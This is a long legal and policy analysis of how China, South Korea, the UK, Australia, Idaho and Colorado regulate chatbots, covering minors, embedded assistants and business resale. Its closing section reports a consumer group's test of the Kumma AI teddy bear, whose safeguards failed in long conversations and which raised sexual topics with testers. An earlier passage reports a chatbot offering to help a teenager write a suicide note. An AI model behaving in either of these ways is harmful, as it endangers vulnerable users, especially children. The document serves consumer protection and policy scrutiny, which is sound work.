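China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, translation in AGORA), in force since August 2023, cover the use of generative AI to provide services "to the public in the [mainland] PRC" that generate text, images, audio, video or other content. The measures exclude companies, universities and other bodies that develop and use generative AI but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public". A laboratory can therefore train a model, and a bank can use one to summarise its own files, without following these rules.

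The provider of a service offered to the public must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out obscenity, false information, and content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. It must work to prevent discrimination, from the choice of training data onwards, and must not endanger anyone's physical or psychological well-being. It must also say whom the service is for and take steps to stop minors from relying on it too much. The provider is responsible for the model's replies as the producer of that content.

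A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, report it and correct the problem through measures such as further training of the model. This duty falls on whoever runs the public service, but an operator that rents its model would usually need the developer's help to meet it.

Whether a developer that sells only to companies owes the content duties depends on how its customers use the model. If they use it only among their own staff, neither the developer nor the customer seems to owe them, and the model could give a bank's analyst answers that a public chatbot may not give. If a customer puts the model into a public app, the developer may be covered too, because the definition of a provider includes those who supply services "through programmable interfaces". *Artificial Intelligence in China*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, says the phrase about the public "has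 a very wide interpretation", so a developer with thousands of business customers would be unwise to count on the exclusion.

China also tracks models and products separately. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and must file with the national authority. An app that uses an already filed model through an API registers with a local office. By the end of February 2026, 796 generative AI services had filed and 481 apps or functions had registered, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*.

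### China's rules for human-like AI

On April 10, 2026, five Chinese government departments published a second set of measures, which took effect on July 15. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says they cover services that simulate a person's personality, thought patterns and communication style to "provide ongoing emotional interaction". Like the 2023 measures, they apply only to services open to the public. But they don't mention foreign providers, as the earlier measures did, and the firm thinks they probably don't apply to those providers.

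Article 2 excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, but only if the service involves no continuing emotional interaction, according to the full text translated by the Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). A homework tool that talks to a pupil every evening about her loneliness could lose the exclusion, even if its maker calls it educational.

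General assistants are harder to place. For 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a note by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, the key word is "continuing": a single exchange with a customer service bot is outside the measures, while long-term emotional companionship is a main target. Neither example settles the case of an assistant that most people use for coding and a few confide in every night. Two legal scholars at Xiamen University, 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, complain that "emotional interaction" is abstract and vague. They would have regulators consider four things:

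- whether the system keeps up many rounds of conversation with the same user
- whether it adapts to that user's history
- whether it goes beyond the task into comfort or companionship
- whether its main purpose is a relationship

A general assistant could easily meet the first three and fail the last. The scholars don't require all four, so their proposal would still leave regulators a good deal of discretion.

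A provider may not generate content that encourages, glorifies or hints at self-harm, or flatter users into a dependence that damages their real relationships. It may not offer minors virtual relatives, partners or similar intimate relationships, and it needs a guardian's consent before it offers other human-like services to a child under 14. Users must register and give details such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. If a user is in extreme distress, the service must calm her and encourage her to seek help. If she is clearly about to harm herself, the provider must step in and contact her guardian or emergency contact. California's Adam's Law lets the operator connect her to a helpline instead.

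The measures' own fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone's life or health has been harmed. Companies probably worry more that the authorities can order them to stop the service, and that app stores must check their safety assessments before listing their apps.

The measures also leave unclear whether they bind the developer of the model behind a companion app. The draft defined a provider as anyone who uses AI to offer human-like interaction, but the final text dropped that definition without replacing it. As 董 and 汪 point out, the article on training data applies to providers that carry out pretraining, so the drafters may have had model suppliers in mind. 董 and 汪 would base a supplier's responsibility on its knowledge and control. A supplier of a general model would owe only general duties, such as lawful training and basic security, until it knew or should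 have known that a customer was building a companion app. That seems fair, although "should have known" will be hard to apply to a developer that sells API access to thousands of customers and reads little of their traffic.

### South Korea's three roles

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts its duties on two kinds of "AI business operators". In the English version from the law firm Shin & Kim, a developer is "a person who develops and provides AI", while the other kind, in effect a service builder, "provides AI products or services using AI provided by an AI developer". Anyone who only receives such a product or service is a user and has no operator duties.

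The Korean name for a service builder translates literally as "AI-using business operator", which misleads many companies. In a column presented in 정 (2026), *우리 회사는 AI를 '쓰는' 쪽 or '제공하는' 쪽* (roughly, "Does our company use AI or provide it?"), the lawyer Lee Geun-woo explains that the distinction depends on whether the AI itself reaches outsiders. A studio that makes a film's graphics with AI is a user, because its audience receives the film and not the AI. If the studio opened an AI chatbot for customers to question directly, it would be a service builder and would have to tell them in advance that the service runs on AI and label the chatbot's output. One company can hold all three roles at once if, for example, it uses a translation tool, builds a support chatbot and develops a screening model by training it itself.

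A service builder becomes a developer if its modifications significantly change the AI's functions. Government guidelines on high-impact AI, meaning AI in sensitive areas where mistakes can seriously affect people, give three factors: whether the original developer could have foreseen the change, whether the purpose changed, and whether the system's structure and functions changed. Tuning the AI's performance for commercial use isn't enough. A company that adds a system prompt and a search of its own documents will probably remain a service builder, while one that trains a general language model on its own data to assess loan applications becomes a developer. A company that commissions a system and effectively controls its design may also be a developer, even if it does no training itself.

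This test considers purpose, as Article 25 of the EU AI Act does, so it suits behaviour rules better than the European Commission's one-third rule for fine-tuning. However, ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the Korean guidelines as "interpretive rather than legally binding".

For high-impact AI, the roles also determine who has which duties. If the developer has managed the risks, prepared explanations and protected users, the law treats the service builder as having done so too, unless the service builder has significantly changed the AI's functions. The service builder must still arrange human oversight, keep records and be able to show that the developer met these duties. The developer only has to make an effort to cooperate, so Lee advises service builders to secure the documents they need by contract.

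The act is weakest where a company uses AI on people who never use it themselves. If an employer buys a hiring system and runs it unaltered in its own personnel office, the employer normally counts as a user, and the act's enforcement decree allows an exemption from the transparency duties for internal work. A job applicant whom the system ranks last is an "affected person", which the act defines separately, but the employer owes her no operator duties. The vendor still has duties, though it probably doesn't know who she is. Lee warns employers that having no operator duties doesn't mean having no responsibility. In the EU, the same employer would at least be a deployer.

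The act also sets safety duties for a tier of powerful systems, those trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). California's SB 53 uses the same number. The US International Trade Administration reports that the act is in a grace period of at least a year, during which officials will generally defer investigations and fines except after serious harm such as a death.

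### The UK's gap for private conversations

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023, written mainly for social media and search engines, covers search services and "user-to-user services", where one person can come across what another has posted or shared. A conversation between one person and a chatbot appears to fall into neither category. *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Lewis Silkin, therefore describes standalone chatbots as outside the act.

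*AI chatbots and online regulation*, by the regulator Ofcom, explains that the act covers a chatbot that meets one of its definitions or forms part of a service that does. The act also treats AI-generated material shared on a user-to-user service like anything else a user posts. If the 14-year-old copied a chatbot's cruel reply onto a social network, the rules would apply to the copy but might not apply to the original reply, which only she had seen.

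Whether the act covers chatbots as search services is less certain. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* records a member of the House of Lords complaining that some companies considered generative AI a search service, fully within the act, while others argued the opposite. A chatbot resembles a search engine much more when it looks things up on the web than when it answers from its weights, and many products now do both.

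The gap became a political problem when people used Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to make sexualised images of women and children without consent. Lewis Silkin explains that Ofcom could open an investigation because the tool was built into a social platform. But Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* reports that Ofcom admitted it lacked the power to deal with the scandal because of how the act applies to chatbots. The two accounts are compatible if Ofcom could examine how the platform handled the images but had little power over the tool that made them.

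The government promised to make all chatbot providers follow the act's rules on illegal content. To do this, it chose Amendment 429B to the Crime and Policing Bill, which lets a minister extend the act by regulation. In the Lords debate of March 18 (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026), a critic objected that the amendment "does not define a chatbot" and ignores harms to children that involve no illegal content. She added that Ofcom has no duty to deal with individual complaints, so a child in trouble with a chatbot has nowhere to go for help. The same day, the Lords voted for a tougher measure that would make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. In *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, RPC expected the government to resist this measure.

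The bill became law on April 29, 2026. The power changes nothing until a minister uses it, so MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) accurately describes chatbots as "set to be brought into scope". The act did create offences aimed at AI generators of intimate images and of child sexual abuse material, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026). A companion act on children's wellbeing and schools gave ministers further powers, and Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* expects them to use both sets of powers.

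The new duties are restricted to illegal content, which limits how far they could protect the girl. Encouraging suicide is a crime in the UK, so regulations could cover a chatbot that urged her to kill herself. They would do little about one that changed the subject or gave her a helpline number that didn't work, since neither reply is illegal.

### Australia's test of what a chatbot can produce

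In Australia, industry groups draft online safety codes, which become enforceable when the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registers them. The Age-Restricted Material Codes have applied to AI since March 2026. eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online* lists "generative AI systems – including companion chatbots" among the services covered, along with search engines, social media and app stores.

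Australia draws the line by type of material. Certain measures in its codes apply only to pornography, self-harm material, high-impact violence and simulated gambling, according to eSafety's *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025). eSafety's *Age Restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026) lists "AI chatbots that can generate sexually explicit and other harmful materials" as the regulator's first enforcement priority for 2026. It therefore matters little whether a company markets its chatbot as a friend or a search assistant.

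In an eSafety statement, the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, says a companion chatbot must protect children either "by preventing the service from generating this content" or through appropriate age assurance. So the capability isn't unlawful in itself under the codes, though it can be under Connecticut's law on companion bots and minors. An operator that trains or filters explicit material out of its chatbot can avoid checking ages for that purpose, while one that wants to sell such material to adults must check which users are adults.

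Read literally, "can generate" would cover almost any product built on a general-purpose model, and Connecticut's rule has the same problem. eSafety reduces the problem by pursuing systemic failures rather than individual incidents. Companies that ignore a direction to comply face penalties of up to A$49.5 million, far more than the Chinese fines. eSafety says some of the four companies it demanded information from in October 2025 improved their age assurance afterwards.

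The Australian codes also require companion chatbots to provide crisis and mental health information. Apart from that requirement, a test based on listed kinds of material misses harms that involve none of them. For example, a chatbot could play a child's boyfriend without using explicit language and persuade her to drop her friends. China's measures forbid that relationship outright, but the Australian codes don't clearly do so.

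### The four routes in four countries

The table uses the same four products as the comparison of US laws. The UK column shows the position before ministers make any new regulations.

| Route | China | South Korea | UK | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's chat app | 2023 measures; human-like measures if the emotional interaction continues over time | Developer must disclose AI | Outside, unless it counts as search | Covered if it can produce restricted material |
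| Assistant in a messaging app | The same, for the messaging company | Messaging company must disclose AI | Covered as part of a user-to-user service | Covered if it can produce restricted material |
| Homework tool | 2023 measures, if pupils count as the public; probably not the human-like measures | Homework company must disclose AI | Probably outside | Doubtful, if the limits on its subject hold |
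| Talking toy | Both sets of measures | Toy maker must disclose AI | Probably outside | Probably covered if it can produce restricted material |

China would require the toy's maker to do the most for the girl. The maker would have to respond to her distress and, if she were clearly in danger, contact a guardian. This requires an account with a guardian's contact details, so a toy that works straight out of the box would need a registration step. At 14, she is just too old for the rule on guardians' consent. The maker could not sell the toy as a child's "best friend" if regulators considered friendship an intimate relationship like those the measures name.

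In South Korea she would learn on every route that she was talking to AI, but the disclosure duty doesn't require a helpline number or a careful reply. On the homework route, it isn't clear whether the "user" is the school, the teacher or the girl. DIGITIMES reported a similar complaint in 2025 from critics who couldn't tell whether the user of medical software under the law was the hospital, the doctor or the patient.

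In the UK, she has the most protection when she uses the assistant through the messaging app, because other people use the app too. It is uncertain how far that protection extends to a private chat with the assistant. In Australia, she has the clearest right to crisis information when she uses a companion chatbot. Of the four, the toy is the most likely to count as one, and the homework tool is the least likely.

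## What happens when the chatbot is a feature inside another app?

British law covers an assistant inside a messaging app but may not cover the same assistant in its own app. Some American laws do roughly the opposite. Idaho's *Conversational AI Safety Act*, which takes effect on July 1, 2027, covers AI software that is open to the general public and "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction". One of its nine exemptions is for a feature inside another app, web interface or computer program "that is not a conversational AI service".

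It isn't clear whether this condition applies to the surrounding app or to the chatbot feature. If it applies to the feature, the clause exempts only features that the law didn't cover in the first place, so it has no effect. Courts generally avoid such interpretations, so the exemption probably depends on the surrounding app. That would exempt any chatbot, however freely it talks, once a company puts it inside an app with some other main purpose. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, a March 2026 article about Idaho's bill and five similar ones, also takes the clause to exempt chatbots inside another service.

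### Four assistants under Idaho's wording

| Assistant | Argument for the exemption | Argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| In a messaging app | People open the app to talk to each other, and the assistant is one feature among many | It has its own chat window and will discuss anything |
| In a search engine | The engine's main purpose is to find web pages | A chat mode with its own web address looks like a separate product |
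| In a word processor | The program is for writing, and another clause exempts chatbots used only for productivity | Some people may talk to it about their lives |
| On a phone or smart speaker | A separate clause exempts voice assistants for consumer devices, whatever they can discuss | People may mostly type to it, or open it as an app |

The messaging assistant matters most for the 14-year-old who says she is thinking of harming herself, and it is probably exempt. One could argue that the law should cover the assistant wherever it appears, because it is itself a "computer program" that simulates conversation. This argument is weak because an exemption is only needed for products that would otherwise fit the definition. If the company also offers the assistant as a separate app, the law applies there, so the girl's legal protection depends on which app she used. The company may well use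 the same safeguards in both, but Idaho couldn't require this.

A short AI summary above search results hardly simulates conversation, so it may fall outside the law without needing an exemption. Google's AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions, comes much closer to doing so. Idaho also excludes search engines from its definition of an operator, but only where they would count as operators "solely because they provide access" to a chatbot. This exclusion covers a search engine that lists somebody else's chatbot in its results. A company that builds a chatbot into its own search engine does more than provide access, so it would need the embedded-feature exemption.

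The word processor is the easiest of the four to exempt, but even it isn't risk-free, because its assistant is meant to help people write. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that ChatGPT offered to help Adam Raine, a California teenager, write his suicide note.

The talking toy's maker could also try to rely on Idaho's voice-assistant clause. The toy has a speaker and responds to speech, so the maker could call it a "voice-activated virtual assistant for a consumer electronic device". The natural reply is that the toy doesn't assist with anything, because its only function is conversation. This argument is harder to make under California's SB 243. According to Public.Law, that law exempts a stand-alone voice device only if it neither sustains a relationship over several interactions nor produces responses likely to stir the user's emotions. A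 toy that remembers its owner and calls itself her best friend doesn't qualify for the exemption.

### What an exempt feature doesn't have to do

Colorado's chatbot act gives a good idea of what an exemption is worth to a company. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026), a nonpartisan summary of the enacted law, describes these duties for operators:

- estimate users' ages
- tell users repeatedly, and when they ask, that they are talking to AI
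- refer users who mention suicide or self-harm to a crisis service
- take measures against sexually explicit content for minors
- take measures against emotional dependence and isolation from real-world support
- offer no incentives for minors to use the service more
- protect minors' data and give them or their parents tools to manage accounts
- avoid presenting the AI as a licensed health, legal, mental health or dietary professional
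- report to the state every year

Under the act, none of these duties apply to an exempt feature, although other laws may. Idaho's duties differ in detail, but they include the disclosure and the crisis procedure that Tobey and colleagues found in all twelve state laws.

### Colorado dropped the exemption, then brought part of it back

The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Requirements for an Operator of a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service*, as introduced in February 2026, had the same embedded-feature clause as Idaho's act. It also exempted bots designed for a "narrow and discrete topic" and voice assistants for consumer devices, with no condition on what they could discuss.

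The House removed the embedded-feature clause. The Colorado General Assembly's text of April 20 omits it and attaches conditions to the other two exemptions. Representative Sean Camacho, a sponsor of the bill, proposed one of these conditions in *House Floor Amendment* L.008. The House text also raised the penalty from $1,000 to $5,000 per violation and counted every unlawful output as a separate violation, which made an exemption more valuable.

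Two weeks later, a Senate committee restored a narrower version through the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* L.019.

| Version | Feature inside another app | Narrow-topic bot | Voice assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced, February 19 | Exempt, as in Idaho | Exempt | Exempt |
| House, April 20 | Not exempt | Exempt if it cannot generate sexually explicit content or "maintain dialogue" about suicide or self-harm | Exempt on the same condition |
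| Senate committee, May 5 | Exempt unless its design encourages companionship or emotional dependence, or it belongs to a social media platform | Unchanged | "Maintain" becomes "encourage" |

The restored exemption is probably in the law that Governor Jared Polis signed on May 29. The official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) repeats L.019's definition of an operator, which suggests that at least part of the committee's work stayed in the bill. But the summary doesn't list the exemptions, and the Senate passed four more amendments on May 8, before the House accepted the Senate's changes.

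If the committee's wording did become law, a word processor's assistant is exempt in Colorado and a search engine's probably is too. The girl's messaging assistant is harder to classify. It is covered if the app is a "social media platform", a term the amendment borrows from another Colorado statute. An app with public posts seems more likely to qualify than one that carries only private messages.

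L.019 also makes the ambiguity in Idaho's clause worse. Its conditions about companionship and social media make most sense if they describe the feature. But the same list also requires that something not be "a conversational artificial intelligence service". If that condition describes the feature too, the exemption again covers only things the law never covered. A court would have to apply some conditions to the feature and others to the surrounding app, or accept that the clause has no effect.

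The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1263* (2026) records that senators in committee adopted the amendment without objection and approved the bill by five votes to none. The bill as a whole divided people who work on child safety. Mothers Against Media Addiction and the National Parents Union testified against it, while the Colorado PTA and an alliance of Boys & Girls Clubs supported it. Cynthia Montoya, whose daughter Juliana died by suicide within a year of starting to use chatbots at 13, also opposed it. According to NPR, Montoya had herself approached Colorado lawmakers about making chatbots safer for minors. Murray's *New Colorado law limits AI chatbot interactions with kids* reports that some advocates thought the final bill didn't go far enough. They didn't necessarily object to this exemption in particular.

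### Who wanted these exemptions?

Transformer compared bills from Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six closely resembled a law Oregon had just passed, but all except Georgia's added an exemption for chatbots inside another service. Neither Oregon's law nor California's SB 243, which NPR describes as the main model for several of this year's bills, has that exemption. The six bills also limited victims' ability to sue and narrowly defined when a company must apply the rules for children.

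Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing in March. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project told Transformer that technology lobbyists were following a familiar strategy of supplying legislators with whole bills and using other groups to create an appearance of local support. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he hadn't seen any model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with lawmakers on particular provisions.

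The shared wording is good evidence that the bills had a common source, but it doesn't identify the source, because legislators also copy from one another. NPR later found, however, that many state bills had heavy input from the technology industry, and that some enacted laws will exempt most of the most popular chatbots. Idaho's embedded-feature clause couldn't do that by itself, since ChatGPT's own app isn't a feature of another product. The clause most benefits companies like Google and Meta, which can add an assistant to search or messaging products that people already use.

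The industry has said little in public to justify this exemption. Google and the sponsors of the bills didn't answer Transformer's questions about it. Bagchi objected to Hawaii's rules on minors, which he thought could force companies to verify ages or collect too much data on how people behave. This argument has some force for embedded features. Without an exemption, the maker of a spreadsheet program might have to estimate the age of everybody who uses its AI helper and remind them every three hours that the helper isn't human, though this would make hardly anyone safer.

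These are good reasons to exempt a spreadsheet but poor ones to exempt an assistant that a teenager can confide in all night, especially if the app already has her account details. An exemption based only on the app's main purpose treats the two alike. Colorado's Senate version is better on this point because it also takes into account how the company designed the feature and whether it is part of a social media platform.

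Google's *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America* calls for a federal law with similar duties. The law would require chatbots to carry disclaimers that they aren't sentient, ban gamified rewards for minors and require "pause-and-direct" protocols for questions about self-harm. A company can sincerely want those rules for its chatbot app and still prefer that they not apply to its search engine.

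Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks's *Conversational AI Services Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill dated June 11, would put the exemption into federal law. It exempts a feature inside another program that "does not have the primary purpose of simulating human conversation", as well as narrow-topic bots and voice assistants, regardless of what they can say. Operators of non-exempt services would have to make reasonable efforts to refer people in crisis to a helpline, give parents tools to manage screen time, and take measures against sexual content and simulated romance for minors. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the rules, starting a year after enactment. The bill has no clause overriding state laws, so stricter state rules on embedded assistants could presumably stay in force.

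### Exemptions for bots that cannot discuss certain subjects

SB 243 exempts a video-game bot only if it sticks to the game and "cannot discuss" mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation about anything else outside the game. Colorado's House text set a similar condition for exempting narrow-topic bots, which must be unable to generate sexually explicit content or maintain a dialogue about suicide or self-harm. These conditions stop a company from avoiding the law by calling a virtual girlfriend a game character or a relationship specialist.

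Read literally, "cannot" is as strict as Connecticut's "capable of" when a product runs on a general-purpose model. Suppose a game studio rents a model to play a shopkeeper and writes a system prompt telling it to discuss only swords and potions. If one player in 50,000 gets the shopkeeper to talk about self-harm, the studio loses the exemption for every player. An older game character would easily qualify because the studio's writers wrote every line it can speak.

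A court could take "cannot" to mean "cannot in ordinary use", which would let most carefully built bots qualify. Someone would then have to decide how much testing is enough and how many failures are too many. Idaho's game clause avoids part of this problem by exempting a bot that "does not discuss" the forbidden subjects, so the studio could argue that a single lapse doesn't change what its shopkeeper normally does. A filter that catches messages about self-harm before they reach the model would strengthen the studio's case under either wording, but it wouldn't guarantee that the bot qualifies, since a filter can miss slang or a misspelling.

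The girl's homework tool may not need to pass this test in Colorado. The House text separately exempts tools that support limited instructional purposes in a school setting, as long as they aren't designed for emotional companionship. The exemption has no condition about self-harm, and L.019 widened it by removing the requirement that the tool be "narrowly tailored".

A bot that qualifies for the exemption has no duty to refer anyone to a crisis service. Suppose a company sells an exempt algebra helper directly to families in Colorado. If a girl types that she is thinking of harming herself, the helper can reply that it can only discuss algebra. Its refusal to maintain a dialogue about self-harm is part of what qualifies it for the exemption, which frees it from the crisis protocol. Colorado's rule makes the helper less likely to give her dangerous advice, but leaves the company free to ignore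 her. An exempt game character in California would also avoid the crisis protocol, along with other duties described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), such as reminding minors to take breaks.

An operator could even put its exemption at risk by adding a safety measure. If the studio programs its shopkeeper to give out a helpline number when a player mentions self-harm, a California regulator might decide that the character can now discuss self-harm. That would be a harsh interpretation, but a cautious lawyer might still advise the studio to leave the number out. The risk is smaller in Colorado, because one fixed message hardly counts as "dialogue".

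L.019's change from "maintain" to "encourage" gives voice assistants more freedom to respond. An assistant could answer a distressed user at some length and remain exempt. But it might also remain exempt if it handled a long conversation about self-harm badly, as long as the user kept the conversation going. An assistant that asked "do you want to tell me more?", as a good listener might, would come closer to encouraging dialogue and losing its exemption.

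Legislators could avoid most of this by making a crisis referral a condition of the exemption. The algebra helper would still be exempt from age checks and annual reports, but it would have to respond to the girl's message with a helpline number. Detecting such messages costs money, but a company that relies on a filter to keep its bot off the subject must already detect them.

### How much harm do embedded assistants do?

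The most serious cases on record involve stand-alone chatbots. NPR counted at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over alleged harm from chatbots, many of them involving children. The deaths it describes followed conversations with ChatGPT, Character.AI chatbots, and Google's Gemini. Idaho's embedded-feature clause wouldn't exempt any of these chatbots when offered in its own app, so although the cases strongly support regulating chatbots, they are a weak argument against this exemption.

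Some of the most direct evidence on embedded assistants comes from tests. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026) evaluated the search engine's AI features between May 19 and July 1, using accounts set up as children's. Grabenstein (2026) reports in *Google's AI search features pose 'unacceptable risk' to children, new report finds* that the group judged the features an "unacceptable risk" to children, and that millions of students use them in classrooms that rely on Google's education tools. Common Sense Media also noticed that Google's family safety guidance mentioned neither AI Mode nor AI Overview, the feature that writes a summary above the search results. Tests like these can show that a feature fails on certain questions, but not how often real children ask them or come to harm afterwards.

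The evidence from social apps is more indirect. In 2025 Reuters reported on Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, and US senators wrote to the company about them. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* quotes Meta's reply that its policies prohibit sexualised content about children and sexual role-play between adults and minors. Meta blamed the coverage on "erroneous and inconsistent" notes in an internal document. The episode raises doubts about how Meta supervised its chatbots, but an internal document is not evidence of what the chatbots said to children. Grok was also an embedded chatbot, but the main victims of that scandal were the people in the images, who could be harmed without ever using it, so a duty to give users a helpline number would not have helped them.

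People may confide less in an assistant they opened to search the web or write an essay. Harm from such assistants may also be harder to notice, since a grieving parent would probably check a companion app before a search history. Colorado's annual reports could have helped distinguish these explanations, because operators must describe how their crisis protocols work. But companies don't have to file reports on exempt features.

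## What happens when AI is sold to a business that passes it on?

Idaho's exemption for embedded features depends on the app around the chatbot, but other exemptions depend on who buys the chatbot and can treat very different sales alike. A furniture retailer may buy an assistant for its staff, a clinic for its patients, or a school for its pupils. A toy maker may buy API access and put the model in a toy bear sold to the public. The retailer chose its assistant and can watch how its staff use it, but the patients, pupils and children didn't choose the AI they use and usually have no contract with the company that trained it.

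Internal use is the easiest of these to exempt. Idaho's act leaves out a program "used by a business solely for internal purposes", and Colorado's drafts do the same. Employers already know who their staff are and owe them duties under employment law, so estimating an accountant's age would achieve little. But a 17-year-old with a weekend job could tell the shop's AI assistant that she is thinking of harming herself, and the chatbot act wouldn't require anyone to give her a helpline number. Presumably this is rare, since few teenagers confide in workplace software.

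### Who is a business's client?

Idaho's exemption extends well beyond internal use. It covers chatbots primarily designed and marketed for commercial use by business entities, including those whose main intended users are "employees, contractors, or clients of business entities". The act defines neither "client" nor "business entity".

In ordinary English, a private clinic's patients are its clients, and so are the families who pay a tutoring firm. A company could therefore build a chatbot for anxious teenagers, sell it only to private clinics and owe none of the act's duties. It would be exempt even from the duty to have a crisis procedure, which these teenagers are more likely than most users to need.

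On a narrower reading, the clients themselves would have to be using the chatbot commercially, because a phrase that begins with "including" normally illustrates what comes before it and doesn't extend it. That would cover an accounting firm's corporate customer checking its invoices, but not a patient describing her panic attacks. But the clause refers to commercial use by the business, and a clinic that offers a chatbot as part of a paid service is arguably using it commercially. For private clinics, the broader reading seems slightly stronger to me on the wording alone, though a court might resist the result.

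Schools are different because a public school isn't a business entity in the usual sense. But the clause depends on how the vendor designs and markets the product as a whole. If the homework company sells mainly to tutoring firms, its tool could be exempt even in the public school that the 14-year-old attends. The company could also argue that the tool needs no exemption because it sits behind a school login and isn't open to the general public.

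A second clause in the Idaho Legislature's text exempts a chatbot that people can use only if they have a "commercial agreement, enterprise contract, or similar business arrangement" with its operator. Pupils haven't signed a contract with the operator, so read literally, the clause doesn't apply to them. But office workers haven't signed their employer's enterprise contract either, and it would be strange for an exemption that covers enterprise contracts to leave them out. A court might therefore treat the buyer's contract as covering everyone the buyer gives access to, including a school's pupils.

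Paying subscribers are the most awkward case. Someone who pays $15 a month for a virtual girlfriend has an agreement with the operator, and if the app has no free version, only people with such an agreement can use it. A broad reading of the clause would let a companion app avoid the law by charging every user.

The words around "commercial agreement" suggest that the legislature had deals between businesses in mind. The act also defines a "minor account holder", which would make little sense if opening an account removed a child from the act's protection. But a service that only enterprise customers can reach isn't open to the general public, so on the narrow reading the clause exempts services that the act never covered. I still expect a court to choose the narrow reading for a companion app, because the broader one would defeat much of the act, though an operator with good lawyers could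 dispute this for a long time.

| Who uses the chatbot | Broad reading of Idaho's clauses | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| A company's staff | Exempt | Exempt |
| A private clinic's patients | Exempt, as clients of a business | Not exempt, because their own use isn't commercial |
| A public school's pupils | Exempt, if the school's contract counts as theirs | Not exempt, because they have no agreement with the operator |
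| Subscribers to a companion app | Exempt, if there is no free version | Not exempt, because a subscription isn't a business arrangement |

### Colorado's wording

Colorado avoids most of these problems. As introduced in February, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026) exempted chatbots "primarily designed and marketed for commercial use by business entities", without mentioning clients or commercial agreements. The House then limited the exemption to listed purposes. In the Colorado General Assembly's text of April 20, the commercial use must be for business operations, productivity, information analysis, internal research, training or technical assistance. A chatbot that comforts patients serves none of these purposes, unless one reads "business operations" very broadly.

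The April text doesn't cover the clinic's patients anyway, because it has exemptions written for health care. One exempts chatbots used by organisations under the federal health privacy law, or by their contractors, for services to those organisations. Another exempts chatbots used by anyone subject to Colorado's Health Care Availability Act, which governs malpractice claims. Neither exemption depends on what the chatbot can say, whereas the text's exemption for narrow-topic chatbots excludes any that can maintain a dialogue about self-harm.

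There is a reasonable case for this. A clinic has licensed staff, and a patient it harms can sue for malpractice, so someone is already accountable for what happens there. The girl's homework tool also has its own exemption in Colorado. The legislature at least had to decide to exempt clinics and schools, whereas in Idaho the answer depends on how a court interprets the word "client". The Senate committee kept the health-care clauses, though later amendments may have changed them.

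### The Kumma bear

Reselling API access inside a consumer product has produced one well-documented failure. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought four AI toys for its annual safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). One was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear with a speaker zipped inside, made by the Singapore company FoloToy. The report says Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but owners could choose another model through a web page. The toy had no age setting, and FoloToy gave no age range.

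The testers asked each toy about dangerous household objects and adult subjects, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. On its default model, Kumma told them where people usually keep knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, though it sometimes advised them to ask an adult. When they switched it to a model from the French developer Mistral, it explained step by step how to light a match.

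In short exchanges about sex or drugs, Kumma usually gave a little information and then changed the subject. In long exchanges, while still running on GPT-4o, its safeguards failed. When a tester mentioned that some people have unusual sexual tastes, the bear listed several and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In other conversations, it raised new sexual scenarios by itself, including some between teachers and students.

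These results have limits. The testers were adults, and in the worst conversation they persistently raised sexual topics. Murray and colleagues accept that a child is unlikely to ask the same questions. The toys also did not always answer the same question the same way, so the transcripts show only a sample of their possible answers. Nobody has reported that a child was hurt by the toys.

One of the four toys couldn't stay connected to the internet long enough to test. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to Elon Musk's chatbot, refused most of the same questions and kept to its limits in long conversations. Curio's privacy policy lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so the rocket may well have used a model from the same developer as the bear. Miko 3, a small robot, retained almost nothing from one prompt to the next, so its conversations had little opportunity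 to drift. With the user's age set to five, it still told testers where to find matches. Nobody outside these companies knows exactly which models the rocket and the robot used, but the comparison still suggests that a toy maker's own choices make a large difference.

#### What the companies did

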